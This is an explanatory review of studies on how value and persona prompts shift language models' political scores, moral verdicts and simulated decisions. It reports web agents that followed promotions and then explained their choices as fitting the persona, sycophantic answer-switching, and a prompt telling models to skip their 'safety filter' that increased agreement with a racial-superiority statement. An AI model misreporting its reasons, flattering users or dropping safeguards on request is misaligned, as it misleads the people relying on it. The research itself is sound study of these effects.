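A prompt that specifies only moral values can also influence political answers. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5.2, a completed moral questionnaire as a description of the model's own moral outlook. The answers either endorsed or rejected every item for a value such as care. The models then took the Political Compass Test. In a separate condition, the questionnaire described a voter, and the model played a political strategist choosing the answers most likely to appeal to that voter.

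The table gives the average score after endorsement minus the average score after rejection, again with the economic axis first.

| Value | Model's own profile | Strategist for a voter |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76, −3.67 | −7.39, −5.31 |
| Fairness | −6.52, −3.89 | −8.44, −5.57 |
| Loyalty | 1.81, 5.36 | 1.91, 8.34 |
| Authority | 2.90, 6.80 | 3.64, 9.28 |
| Purity | 0.61, 4.83 | 1.15, 7.09 |
| Utilitarianism | 2.35, 1.95 | 3.50, 4.60 |

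The directions match those psychologists have found in people, with care and fairness on the left and authority and purity on the authoritarian right. But the gap between the two profiles is probably larger than the effect of an ordinary value prompt, because few people would reject every statement about care.

Yuan and colleagues also compared the models with human participants on utilitarianism. The 30 people who mostly favoured utilitarian choices scored 0.8 points further right and 1.9 points more authoritarian than 30 who mostly didn't. The models' social shift was about the same size as the human difference, but their economic shift was three times as large.

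Every shift in the table is larger when the model acts as a strategist. A strategist has reason to exaggerate, so the larger shifts don't necessarily mean that the models hold back when they answer as themselves.

### Does the test measure politics or compliance?

Most of these studies used forced choice, in which the model must pick one of a few labels. A model told to be an authoritarian can comply by picking whichever label sounds authoritarian, which does not show that it would argue for the position. Forced choice can also make a model that was reluctant to take a side look as if it had changed its views. In the study by Bućan and colleagues, models with no persona chose the neutral option 38% of the time on average, and Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose it 82% of the time. With the strongest left-wing persona, the average fell to 2%, so part of the measured shift came from models taking a position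 where they had previously taken none.

The test format can even make a model with no political leaning appear to have one. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would get an authoritarian score of +4.4 on the social axis. They removed this effect by averaging over different orders of the options, but a general tendency to agree is harder to remove. One of their prompts told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In an experiment with written answers, this prompt moved social scores in the authoritarian direction in all twelve model variants, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. It also raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by 1.3 steps on the four-step scale.

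That experiment is a limited check on the effect of forced choice, because the models wrote a free answer first and then picked the label that matched it. Scores from ordinary chat were about 0.7 points further left and more libertarian than those from direct multiple choice, a difference within the margin of error. When Qwen models reasoned at length first, the differences were 1.9 and 1.5 points. These shifts are small compared with the 14 points between Gemma 3 12B's Marxist and laissez-faire personas, but the comparison rests on only twelve matched prompts per model. Grok's answers to the Times are also evidence that a system prompt can change a model's free-text answers.

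In ordinary conversation, how much a user's politics changes the answer can depend heavily on the model. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. In each, a scripted user revealed a political identity in small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT mirrored every user's view, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position with every user.

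Timoneda varied the user's identity and didn't assign the systems a persona, so a persona prompt might stop these refusals. Bućan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 three of the most extreme personas and allowed it to refuse any statement. It refused 5 times in 420 answers, though it still only had to choose a label.

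## Do prompts change verdicts when values conflict?

A model can rate every value highly on a questionnaire, but in a dilemma it has to choose one value over another. Suppose a friend has worked hard to cook a dish that a guest dislikes. Eating it shows care for the friend, while leaving it is honest. To follow a prompt that puts honesty first, a model has to recommend hurting the friend's feelings, and any trained tendency towards kindness would make it less likely to do so.

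A model's default value priorities, which a prompt has to shift, can also change when the model faces a concrete case. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a questionnaire with their advice on dilemmas. Relative to other values, tradition and benevolence ranked higher in the advice than in the questionnaire answers for all ten models, and conformity ranked lower for nine. A questionnaire score is therefore a poor baseline for judging how a prompt changes a verdict.

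### Steering GPT-4-turbo with OpenAI's principles

The dinner guest dilemma comes from *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024), a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas generated with GPT-4. Each dilemma offers two actions, and GPT-4 also listed the values behind each one. The model under test answers only "Action 1" or "Action 2", and the study credits it with all the values listed for that action.

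For their steering test, the team used 16 principles from the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. They had GPT-4-turbo pick out the values that support each principle and the values that oppose it. For "Protect people's privacy", privacy and confidentiality were on one side, with transparency, curiosity and freedom of expression on the other. They repeated this step ten times and gave less weight to values that came up less often. The score for a principle is

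score = Σ (times chosen × weight), supporting values − Σ (times chosen × weight), opposing values

With no steering, GPT-4-turbo scored 6.0 − 7.5 = −1.5 on privacy, a slight preference for openness.

The team then wrote two system prompts for each principle, one favouring each side. If the prompts worked, one would raise the score and the other would lower it, but in general this didn't happen. Both privacy prompts moved the model towards privacy. On the principle "Don't try to change anyone's mind", both prompts moved it towards understanding and empathy, even though one of them contained an instruction to prioritise actions that let it "exert influence and control effectively". Chiu and colleagues conclude that users cannot effectively steer the model's priorities with system prompts.

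The wording of the prompts makes that conclusion less secure, because a model that followed some of them exactly would seem impossible to steer. The prompt meant to favour openness over privacy ended with the statement that information should flow freely "but not at the expense of safety or privacy". The prompt against respecting creators' rights included an instruction to avoid exploitation, disrespect and dishonesty.

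Some of the scores also rest on very few choices. On "Don't try to change anyone's mind", the unsteered score of 0.9 came from five values the model had chosen once each. Without the one choice that counted for empathy, the score would have been −0.1. The prompt about influence and control was fairly direct and still moved the model the wrong way, so hedged wording can't explain everything. With so few choices, though, the movement could be chance.

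### Steering ten newer models with personas

Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects. They wrote 36 scenarios that each set two opposing Schwartz values against each other. In one, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse, and stopping to help means losing the record. Each model gave advice with no persona and then as each of two stakeholders, who in this scenario were "An athlete focused on legacy and records" and a sportsman who puts compassion before victory.

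GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 6 on how much its author resembled someone for whom a given value is a core guiding principle. Each score is that rating minus the average rating of the model that wrote the answer, so 0 means average for that model.

In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest under the personas that favoured it, lowest under the personas that favoured its rival, and in between with no persona. Chance alone would produce this order in about 17, since three conditions have six possible orders. The 100 tests aren't fully independent, because the same answer counts for one value and against its rival, but that overlap can't explain a result so far above chance.

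The team also prompted GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as an individual whose worldview and decisions are "strictly governed by a single supreme principle", followed by the value and its definition. The requested value ranked first in all 20 combinations of model and value. In two of these, it already ranked first by default, but power and hedonism had been the bottom two for both models.

The 93 figure reflects only the direction of each shift. The table shows the scores for power, along with the average gap between favourable and opposing personas across all ten values, calculated from the study's published scores.

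| Model | Power, favourable persona | Power, no persona | Power, opposing persona | Average gap, all values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | −1.67 | −1.83 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.42 | −1.95 | −1.98 | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | −1.77 | −1.94 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2.42 | −1.41 | −1.91 | 3.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.82 | −1.55 | −1.91 | 2.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.42 | −1.61 | −1.71 | 3.49 |
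| Qwen3-Max | 2.12 | −1.88 | −1.88 | 2.76 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.21 | −1.66 | −1.79 | 3.15 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 2.10 | −1.74 | −1.87 | 2.59 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | −0.59 | −1.66 | −1.76 | 1.24 |

GPT-5.6 Sol produced the expected order for all ten values, but its expressed values shifted less than those of any other model except Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's shifted nearly three times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even when prompted to act as a stakeholder who cared about power, GPT-5.6 Sol expressed power less than the average value.

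### Why did the two studies disagree?

Newer models may be easier to steer, and neither study can rule this out because the two have no model in common. But the table includes an older and a newer model from each of four developers, and they show no consistent trend. The gap was larger in the newer model for DeepSeek and Qwen and smaller for OpenAI and Doubao, although the newer Doubao is a "Lite" version.

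The difference in prompts is a more convincing explanation. A persona "focused on legacy and records" leaves little doubt about which values to favor, and a "single supreme principle" leaves even less. The system prompts in DailyDilemmas were longer and vaguer, and some were hedged. Running the direct prompts on the DailyDilemmas choices would show how much the wording matters.

The studies also measured different outcomes, and a value can become prominent in a model's reasoning without affecting its decision. Suppose a model with no persona advises the athlete to stop and help, and barely mentions the record. Playing the athlete who cares about his legacy, it might write a paragraph about years of training and the pain of losing the record, but still stop to help. The judge would probably give achievement a higher score, while a study that recorded only the choice would find no change.

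Zhang and colleagues don't report how many recommendations changed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's average gap on power was 4.33 points, out of a possible 5 on the 1-to-6 scale, so many of its recommendations probably changed along with its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's average gap of 1.31 could come mostly from changes in its reasoning.

In a smaller experiment in the same study, the base model Qwen2.5-32B-Base also scored highest on a value under the favourable personas and lowest under the opposing ones. This suggests that the judge's test is fairly easy to pass. The judge rates what kind of person seems to have written the answer, so continuing in the persona's voice may be enough.

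A binary choice has the opposite weakness, because it can miss real changes. If a prompt moves a model from strongly preferring an action to barely preferring it, its choice stays the same. GPT-4-turbo's priorities may therefore have shifted more than its choices did.

### How far can a verdict move?

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measures how far describing a character's priority changes a model's verdict, using 345 long, human-written dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government. In one, a bank employee must either debit a customer's account without consent or let a colleague lose her job. Given a description of "Character A", the model judges whether the action would be acceptable from that character's perspective, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

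From these answers the team calculates conditional steerability, which is steerability towards one value when it conflicts with another. For a conflict between safety and self-esteem, they place the model's verdicts on a scale from 0 (all favour safety) to 1 (all favour self-esteem), with "ambiguous" counting as 0.5. They take one reading without a character and one with each of two characters who see both sides but put different values first. Then

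steerability towards safety = b/a

steerability towards self-esteem = c/d

Here a is the distance from the model's default to 0, and b is how far the first character moves the verdicts toward 0. The distance from the default to 1 is d, and c is how far the second character moves the verdicts toward 1.

For example, a model moves from a default of 0.6 to 0.15 with the character who puts safety first, and to 0.9 with the one who puts self-esteem first. Its steerability towards safety is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75, and its steerability towards self-esteem is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The first shift is larger, but each covers three quarters of the available distance. Dividing by that distance corrects for differences in starting position, which complicated the political results. However, the ratio becomes unreliable when the default is close to one end, because a tiny shift towards that end can cover most of the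 remaining distance.

The team applied this measure to a smaller and a larger model from each of five families: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The more strongly a model preferred one value by default, the harder it tended to be to steer towards the other, but the overall correlation was only −0.24. The correlation was stronger for Qwen (−0.63) and Llama (−0.55), and not statistically significant for the other three families. The larger models were easier to steer overall, while the smaller ones were more often easier to steer towards one value than towards its rival.

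These yes-or-no verdicts followed the character's priority closely. When the character leaned one way, the verdict was correct in 93% of cases for GPT-4o, 95% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 97% for DeepSeek-3.1, but only 54% for Llama 3.1 8B. So a restricted answer format doesn't by itself make a model look rigid, which suggests that the apparent rigidity in DailyDilemmas came from its prompts.

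But the question was what Character A would accept. A model can answer that correctly without adopting the character's priorities, just as the models in the previous section could play strategists for voters of any persuasion. When Lee and colleagues put the question in the first person instead, accuracy fell and most value pairs became less steerable. But steering towards safety over self-esteem worked better in the first person, which the team suggests is because training had already emphasised safety.

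Models also did badly when the character gave both values equal weight. The correct answer in these cases was "ambiguous", but GPT-5 gave it only 24% of the time and DeepSeek-3.1 only 12%. So a developer who asks a model to weigh two values equally may still get one-sided verdicts.

This weakness complicates another of the paper's findings. Accuracy dropped sharply when a character moved from favouring one value to endorsing both, which Lee and colleagues interpret as difficulty with changing values. But when a character endorses both, the correct answer is again "ambiguous". GPT-5's accuracy fell by 38 points in these cases, but by only 4 when the character faced a challenge and kept the original priority.

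### Matching the spread of human verdicts

A prompt can also aim to make a model's verdicts vary as much as people's do. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A model judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The gap between them is

gap = |share of people who answered "acceptable" − share of model answers that were "acceptable"|

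If 55% of people find an action acceptable and the model says so every time, the gap is 45 points.

The team extracted the values that people mentioned in their explanations and grouped them into 60, including autonomy and punctuality. For each run, they sampled a new profile, favoring values that people often raised on that topic. The prompt gave each value a weight from 0 to 1 and told the model to base its judgment entirely on the profile.

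The average gap fell to 8 points, compared with 22 for the best alternative, a panel that combined the verdicts of several models. On the dilemmas that divided people most, it fell from 31 points to 5. The paper doesn't name the model that produced the steered verdicts. The models in its other tests dated from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-4o-mini, o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender did not improve on plain GPT models.

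This is good evidence that the prompt changed verdicts, but weaker evidence that each verdict followed its profile. Without the profiles, the models often gave the same answer every time to a divisive dilemma. If the human splits on divisive dilemmas are spread evenly between 50–50 and 60–40, a model that answered "acceptable" exactly half the time would miss the human split by only about 5 percentage points on average. Random answers would match human opinion about as well as the profiles did on the most divisive dilemmas, but would match it poorly where people agree.

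Russo and colleagues also tried profiles based on six broad moral foundations, drawn in the same way, but these brought no improvement. Since those profiles also varied from run to run, this is evidence that randomness isn't the whole explanation. A stricter test would hold the dilemma fixed and check whether profiles that favour loyalty, for example, produce different verdicts from profiles that favour honesty.

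The profile prompt also changed the reasons the models gave. The ten most common values made up 82% of all the values in the models' explanations without the profiles and 51% with them, compared with 35% in people's explanations.

### Personas and the degree of blame

Verdicts can also move by degrees, as they did in Liu, Song and colleagues' *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025). The team gave four models 131 disputes from everyday relationships and asked who was more to blame, on a scale from 1 (the person telling the story) to 5 (the others involved). They chose disputes that people had rated 3 on average. The prompts used 500 personas, each combining an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality traits.

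For GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, the average rating in every persona group was below the midpoint of 3, meaning each group put more blame on the narrator than on the other people involved. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most and libertarian-left personas least. With no persona, GPT-4o averaged 2.86. The fourth model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, didn't show this tendency to blame the narrator.

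Conservative personas gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal personas gave more to care and fairness, which is a familiar political divide. So for three of the models, the persona affected which values the answers favoured, but the average verdict stayed on the same side.

An average over 131 disputes can hide reversals in individual cases. In the second part of the study, Liu and colleagues staged debates between personas whose first verdicts on a dispute conflicted. The persona must therefore have changed the verdict in some disputes, even though the group averages stayed on one side.

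### Changes that no value prompt caused

Verdicts also change for reasons unrelated to the requested value. Russo and colleagues ran the same models at temperatures of 0 and 1, with no value profile. The higher temperature alone reduced the gap with human verdicts from 34 to 25 points for GPT-4o-mini and from 41 to 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also reversed some political answers just by swapping contested terms.

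The situation described in a prompt can also have a systematic effect. Zhang and colleagues told ten models that any delay would cause "total systemic failure" and that they must choose at once between the two values. The prompt favoured neither value, yet all ten models gave security more priority, by an average of 0.58 points, and hedonism less. Talk of imminent collapse brings security to mind, so this is an effect of context and not random noise. The security shift is about a quarter of the 2.46-point average gap between favourable and opposing personas.

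A count of reversed verdicts is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose a value prompt reverses 15 verdicts out of 100, and a reworded prompt that names no value reverses 10. The value prompt has probably worked if 14 of its 15 reversals go in the requested direction. If they split eight to seven, it may have done little more than add noise to the model's answers.

Testing both sides of a conflict is just as important, because a prompt can move choices away from the requested value. GPT-4-turbo shifted towards privacy both when Chiu and colleagues prompted it to favour privacy and when they prompted it to favour openness. If they had tested only the privacy prompt, the steering would have looked successful.

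## Do models act on the values they are prompted to hold?

When a model judges a dilemma, it gives an opinion about what somebody should do. To test whether prompted values also affect behaviour, researchers have the model make decisions itself, such as how to split some money, which groceries to buy or whether a patient should have surgery now. The scenarios are all simulated, so these experiments don't test real conduct, but most of them require the model to do more than describe itself.

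### Prompted characters in economic games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and chooses how much to give to a second player, who has to accept the split. Someone who cared only about their own earnings would give nothing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, had GPT-3.5 play both games, with these payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma:

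| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | $5 each | $0 for the player, $7 for the partner |
| Player defects | $7 for the player, $0 for the partner | $3 each |

The player always earns more by defecting, getting $7 instead of $5 if the partner cooperates and $3 instead of $0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they earn $3 each instead of the $5 each they would have earned by cooperating.

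The prompts described the player as one of four kinds of character, with three descriptions for each kind. One altruist was "a selfless philanthropist", for example, and one competitor was "a ruthless equities trader". A control group got a neutral description or none. In the prisoner's dilemma, each character played six rounds against a scripted partner. Some partners always cooperated, some always defected, and others copied the player's previous move (tit for tat).

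The table shows the average share of money each group gave away and the average share of rounds in which it cooperated. It combines results from three versions of GPT-3.5, from March, June and November 2023, which newer models have long since replaced.

| Character | Dictator game, share given | Prisoner's dilemma, rounds cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
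| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

In the dictator game, the prompts mostly worked. Selfish and competitive characters gave almost nothing, while the typical altruistic or cooperative character gave half. The one failure was that altruists were not significantly more generous than cooperators.

The results for the prisoner's dilemma are harder to judge, because cooperating can be the selfish choice when a game is repeated. Against a tit-for-tat partner who starts by cooperating, a player who always defects earns 7 + 5 × 3 = $22 over the six rounds. One who always cooperates earns $30, and one who cooperates five times and then defects earns $32. So a selfish character has a good reason to cooperate with that partner. A competitive character, who wants to beat the partner, does not, because defecting never leaves a player behind. The competitive characters'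 34% cooperation rate is therefore a clearer failure to act on the prompted value than the selfish characters' 41%.

Phelps and Russell also predicted that altruists would keep cooperating with partners who exploited them. Only the November version of the model did this, cooperating at least 75% of the time with every type of partner. The two earlier versions cooperated less when the partner defected. Cooperative characters returned cooperation, as predicted, but so did the control group, which suggests that doing so was GPT-3.5's default.

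The game instructions gave the model the aim of earning money, which works against an altruistic prompt, but also required it to make decisions "consistent with the role outlined earlier". The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3.5 could turn a description of a character into suitable moves when instructed to, but not whether the description would have been enough on its own.

### Personas that changed the questionnaire but not the behaviour

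*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more negative result. It examines personality traits, which describe how a person tends to behave, rather than values. Its twelve models range from Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

Each model filled in two questionnaires. One measured the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The other measured self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and work towards goals. The models then did four tasks adapted from psychology:

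- In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, while a bad card costs points and ends the game, so choosing more cards counts as taking more risk.
- In a word-sorting task, the model assigned words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups, which gives a measure of stereotyping.
- In a quiz, the model answered factual questions, rated its confidence, and then rated it again after seeing its own answer. This gives two measures of honesty, one for overconfidence and one for inconsistency.
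- In a test of sycophancy, the model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma and then faced a user who favoured the opposite answer. Switching sides counts as sycophantic.

Without a persona, the models' questionnaire answers predicted their behavior poorly. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction psychologists expect in people, compared with 50% by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model whose links matched the expected direction more often than chance, at 82%.

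Han and colleagues then tested two personas, each written in three ways using lists of trait words. The agreeable persona should have made the models more sycophantic, and the self-regulated one should have made them more cautious with the cards.

Their analysis tried to work out from a model's answers whether the prompt had contained the persona. In simplified form, the regression was

log(odds that the persona was present) = a + β × score + other terms

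The score is a result from the questionnaire or one of the tasks, measured in units of its standard deviation. A one-unit increase multiplies the odds by e^β, so a β of zero means the score does not help distinguish the two conditions.

| Persona | Score used to detect it | β | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Stated agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
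| Self-regulated | Stated self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.2 |

The ranges cover the three ways of writing each persona. Questionnaire answers revealed the persona every time, but risk-taking never did, and sycophancy was at best a weak and inconsistent sign of it.

A large β means that a score reliably separates the two conditions, but the change in the score may still be small. If a persona raised every agreeableness score from about 4.0 to about 4.3 with hardly any variation between runs, β would be very large.

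### Were the tasks a fair test?

A persona that has no effect on behaviour would produce this result, but so would tasks that don't measure the trait. The card game is the more doubtful of the two. Its prompt states how many good and bad cards there are, what each is worth, and that the goal is to "maximize total points". That makes it a calculation with a correct answer. Suppose there are 30 good cards worth 10 points each and two bad ones that cost 100. With g good cards left, the expected gain from turning over one more is

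(10g − 200) / (g + 2)

This stays positive until only 20 good cards are left, so the best plan is to turn over ten cards. An eleventh makes no difference on average. A model that follows the instruction should answer "ten" with or without a persona, and self-control has no obvious bearing on the arithmetic.

The sycophancy task matches its trait, agreeableness, more closely, but an agreeable person can disagree kindly, and the model is asked which answer it thinks is more ethical. To link agreeableness to sycophancy in people, the paper's main text cites a study of how agreeableness relates to theory of mind, but theory of mind is the ability to work out what others are thinking, which is very different from giving in to them.

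Han and colleagues also picked these two tasks because they had shown the most counterintuitive patterns without a persona, which made them a hard test from the start. They defend the tasks by arguing that developers rarely train models on them, and they note that the result held for all three ways of writing the personas. But varying the personas doesn't help if the tasks measure something other than the intended behaviour. A more useful check would be to add a prompt that names the behaviour, such as "you avoid gambles" or "you give way when people disagree with you". If that prompt changed the results and the trait words didn't, the problem would lie in getting from the trait to the behaviour. If neither changed the results, the task would be at fault.

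The study is therefore strong evidence against using a questionnaire to check whether a persona has affected behaviour, but much weaker evidence that personas have no effect on it.

### Value prompts and reported behaviour

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) came to a far more optimistic conclusion in *Teaching Values to Machines*, which used Schwartz values. They wrote one prompt for each of the ten values. The prompt for power, for example, began "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then defined power in terms of prestige and dominance. They tested seven models: Flan-T5-XXL, Mixtral 8x7B, two sizes of Llama 3, two sizes of GPT-OSS, and Qwen3 235B. The models answered over five million questions in total.

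Each model completed a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and five tests of what the team calls behaviour. The tests covered how likely the model would be to donate to various causes, how helpful it is, how often it does certain everyday things, its personality, and its choices in a game that trades its own earnings against a charity's.

The team tested whether values and behaviour are linked in the models as they are in people. For example, people who care more about benevolence might also help others more often. The team correlated every value with every behaviour in the models' answers and did the same with published human data. They then correlated the two sets of correlations, so a score of 1 means the links have the same pattern in models and people.

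To imitate a human population, the team mixed the ten value prompts according to the share of people in whom each value is dominant. About 53% of people have no single dominant value, and runs of the model without a value prompt represented them best. With this mix, the models' value structure closely resembled the human one, with similarity scores from 0.77 for GPT-OSS 20B to 0.88 for Llama 3 70B. The links between values and behaviour matched the human ones less closely, with an average correlation of 0.59. When the team replaced the value prompt with a completed questionnaire from someone who held the value, the average fell to 0.42, so stating the value explicitly generally worked better than giving examples of it.

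This correlation compares the pattern of the links, not their strength. If three links have correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in people but 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in a model, the score is 1, even though the links between values and answers are three times as strong in the model. A set of models with one exaggerated priority each could therefore appear very human by this measure.

The results also don't contradict *The Personality Illusion* as much as they seem to. In every test of behaviour except the charity game, the model describes itself, and Han and colleagues also found that personas easily change self-descriptions. A prompt about benevolence should raise both a model's rating of benevolence and its claim to help others often, whether or not the model would be more helpful in practice.

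### The gap between values and actions without a value prompt

A prompted model that sometimes acts against its stated values may be no less consistent than a model with no prompted values. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) provides a baseline for this comparison. Its test, ValueActionLens, covers 56 values from Schwartz's theory, such as equality and social power. It places each value in 132 scenarios that combine a country and a topic, such as health in Nigeria.

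The model first states whether it agrees with the value in that scenario. In a separate prompt, it chooses between an action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. For example, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with social power in the scenario about health in Nigeria but then chose the action that expressed it. Such an action might be choosing the family's doctors and making sure everyone goes along. Each result is an average over eight versions of the prompt.

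In one study of seven models, GPT-4o-mini had the highest average "alignment rate" (0.56) and GPT-3.5 Turbo the lowest (0.18). The rates for GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek R1 model tended to be lower for African and Asian countries than for North American and European ones.

A rate of 0.56 sounds as if GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself nearly half the time. In fact, its stated value and its action disagreed in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15%. The alignment rate is an F1 score, a measure that researchers usually use to grade classifiers:

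F1 = 2B / (2B + M)

M is the number of mismatches. The paper codes disagreement with a value as 1 and agreement as 0, so in a standard F1 score, B is the number of cases in which the model both rejected the value and chose the action against it. For GPT-4o-mini, B is roughly 740. The formula leaves out the remaining 5,500 or so cases, in which the model accepted the value and acted on it. A model that rarely rejects a value can therefore get a low score even with few mismatches.

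Some of those contradictions may also come from flawed test items. A language model generated the actions, and 27 people with relevant cultural backgrounds rated 88% of a sample of 90 as correct. A fair baseline for GPT-4o-mini is therefore a gap of at most 15%.

### Can a moral profile narrow the gap?

Lekkerkerker (2026) adapted this test to find out whether a prompt can make models more consistent. The study, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology titled *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory*, used 616 new scenarios with six possible actions in each. The prompts set six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty) to "HIGH" or "LOW" and listed words associated with each. The settings combine to make 64 profiles.

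The table shows how often the three models contradicted their stated position. The averages with a profile come from the thesis's published totals.

| Model | Contradictions, no profile | Contradictions, average with a profile | Profiles that reduced contradictions | F1, no profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32% | 36% | 13 of 64 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10% | 14% | 16 of 64 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78% | 72% | 45 of 64 | 0.34 |

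Most profiles widened the gap for Llama and Gemma. They usually narrowed it for Qwen, but Qwen's gap was so large to begin with that the model still contradicted itself in most scenarios. The F1 score is misleading here because it ranks Qwen as the most consistent of the three models, when it was by far the least consistent.

In 477 of Qwen's 480 contradictions without a profile, the model rejected the value when asked about it and then chose an action that expressed it. If it had answered both questions at random, it would have contradicted itself only about half the time, and equally in both directions. More likely, the wording of one question pushed it towards "disagree" and the wording of the other pushed it towards the action that expressed the value, and a profile can do little to counter those effects.

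These models are very small, so the thesis provides little evidence about what a moral profile would do for a larger one. Its outcome also isn't quite the same as acting on a prompted value, because a profile could close the gap between what a model says about a value and what it does by changing only what it says.

### Value prompts in web agents

Web agents take more realistic actions, with a language model reading web pages and then clicking and typing to complete a task. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave four such agents 14 tasks on copies of websites such as Amazon, Airbnb and Google Flights. The tasks included buying groceries, booking flights and renting cars.

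There were twelve personas, each with one value or preference. Some prompts stated the user's value in general terms, such as universalism or frugality. Others stated a preference that corresponds to something on the page, such as vegan food. In a baseline condition, the prompt stated only the task.

Both kinds of prompt consistently moved the agents' choices in the requested direction, and they also changed how the agents worked. Without a persona, the agents tended to take the shortest route to any acceptable result, and their choices leaned towards frugality and conformity. With a persona, they used more of the site's filters and looked at more of the page. These results are better evidence of an effect on behaviour than questionnaire answers, because the page contains no questions about the agent's values.

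But in six of the 14 tasks, the researchers had added discount labels, best-seller badges and similar promotions, which often overrode the persona. The agents then stopped searching sooner and explained their choice as if it fit the persona's values. An agent's explanation is therefore poor evidence that it acted on the values it was prompted to hold.

A discount label and a best-seller badge appeal to frugality and conformity, the two values the agents favoured by default. Promotions may therefore have worked partly by returning the agents to their trained defaults, but they could just as well have worked only because they were bright and prominent. Placing an equally bright badge on the more expensive or unusual items would help separate the two explanations.

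### Which parts of a persona show in decisions?

In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked more closely at how a persona's description affects a decision. In October 2026, they simulated a hospital department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a condition in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. One agent chaired the discussion and made the final decision. Most of the agents, including the chair, ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

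The team generated the case reports and risk assessments once and reused them word for word, so every chair received the same evidence. Only the prompts for the chair and its deputy changed. The chair's prompt assigned an autocratic, avoidant or consultative persona, or none.

Each persona had two versions. The first set rules of conduct. For instance, the autocratic chair had to decide quickly and dismiss objections, while the avoidant chair had to magnify risks and prefer not to operate. The second described only traits and motives, without mentioning treatment, tests or the patient's family. It gave the avoidant chair's first thought as "who will be held responsible if it goes wrong".

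| Persona | Operate now, persona written as rules | Operate now, traits only |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic | 93% | about 78% |
| None | 57% | 57% |
| Avoidant | 2% | about 15% |

Prompts that gave only traits kept 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant effect, and the figures for traits alone follow from these percentages. Nearly all the chairs planned for surgery at some point, so the personas mostly affected whether it would happen now or after more tests.

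The effect of the rules shows that the model follows instructions. The effect of the traits is more interesting because the model had to work out that an anxious chair would order more tests and delay the decision. It did this for some aspects of the characters but not others. Autocratic chairs described only by their traits decided quickly but didn't ignore warning signs in the patient's record or omit a backup plan. Avoidant chairs delayed but didn't hand the decision over to the family, even though the prompt described them as "drawn to spreading that weight across as many people as possible".

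Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training may have made the model reluctant to behave in these ways. The design of the meeting could also have contributed. Before each decision, the program gave the chair a list of the important warning signs and told it to respond to them, so a chair of any character would find them hard to ignore.

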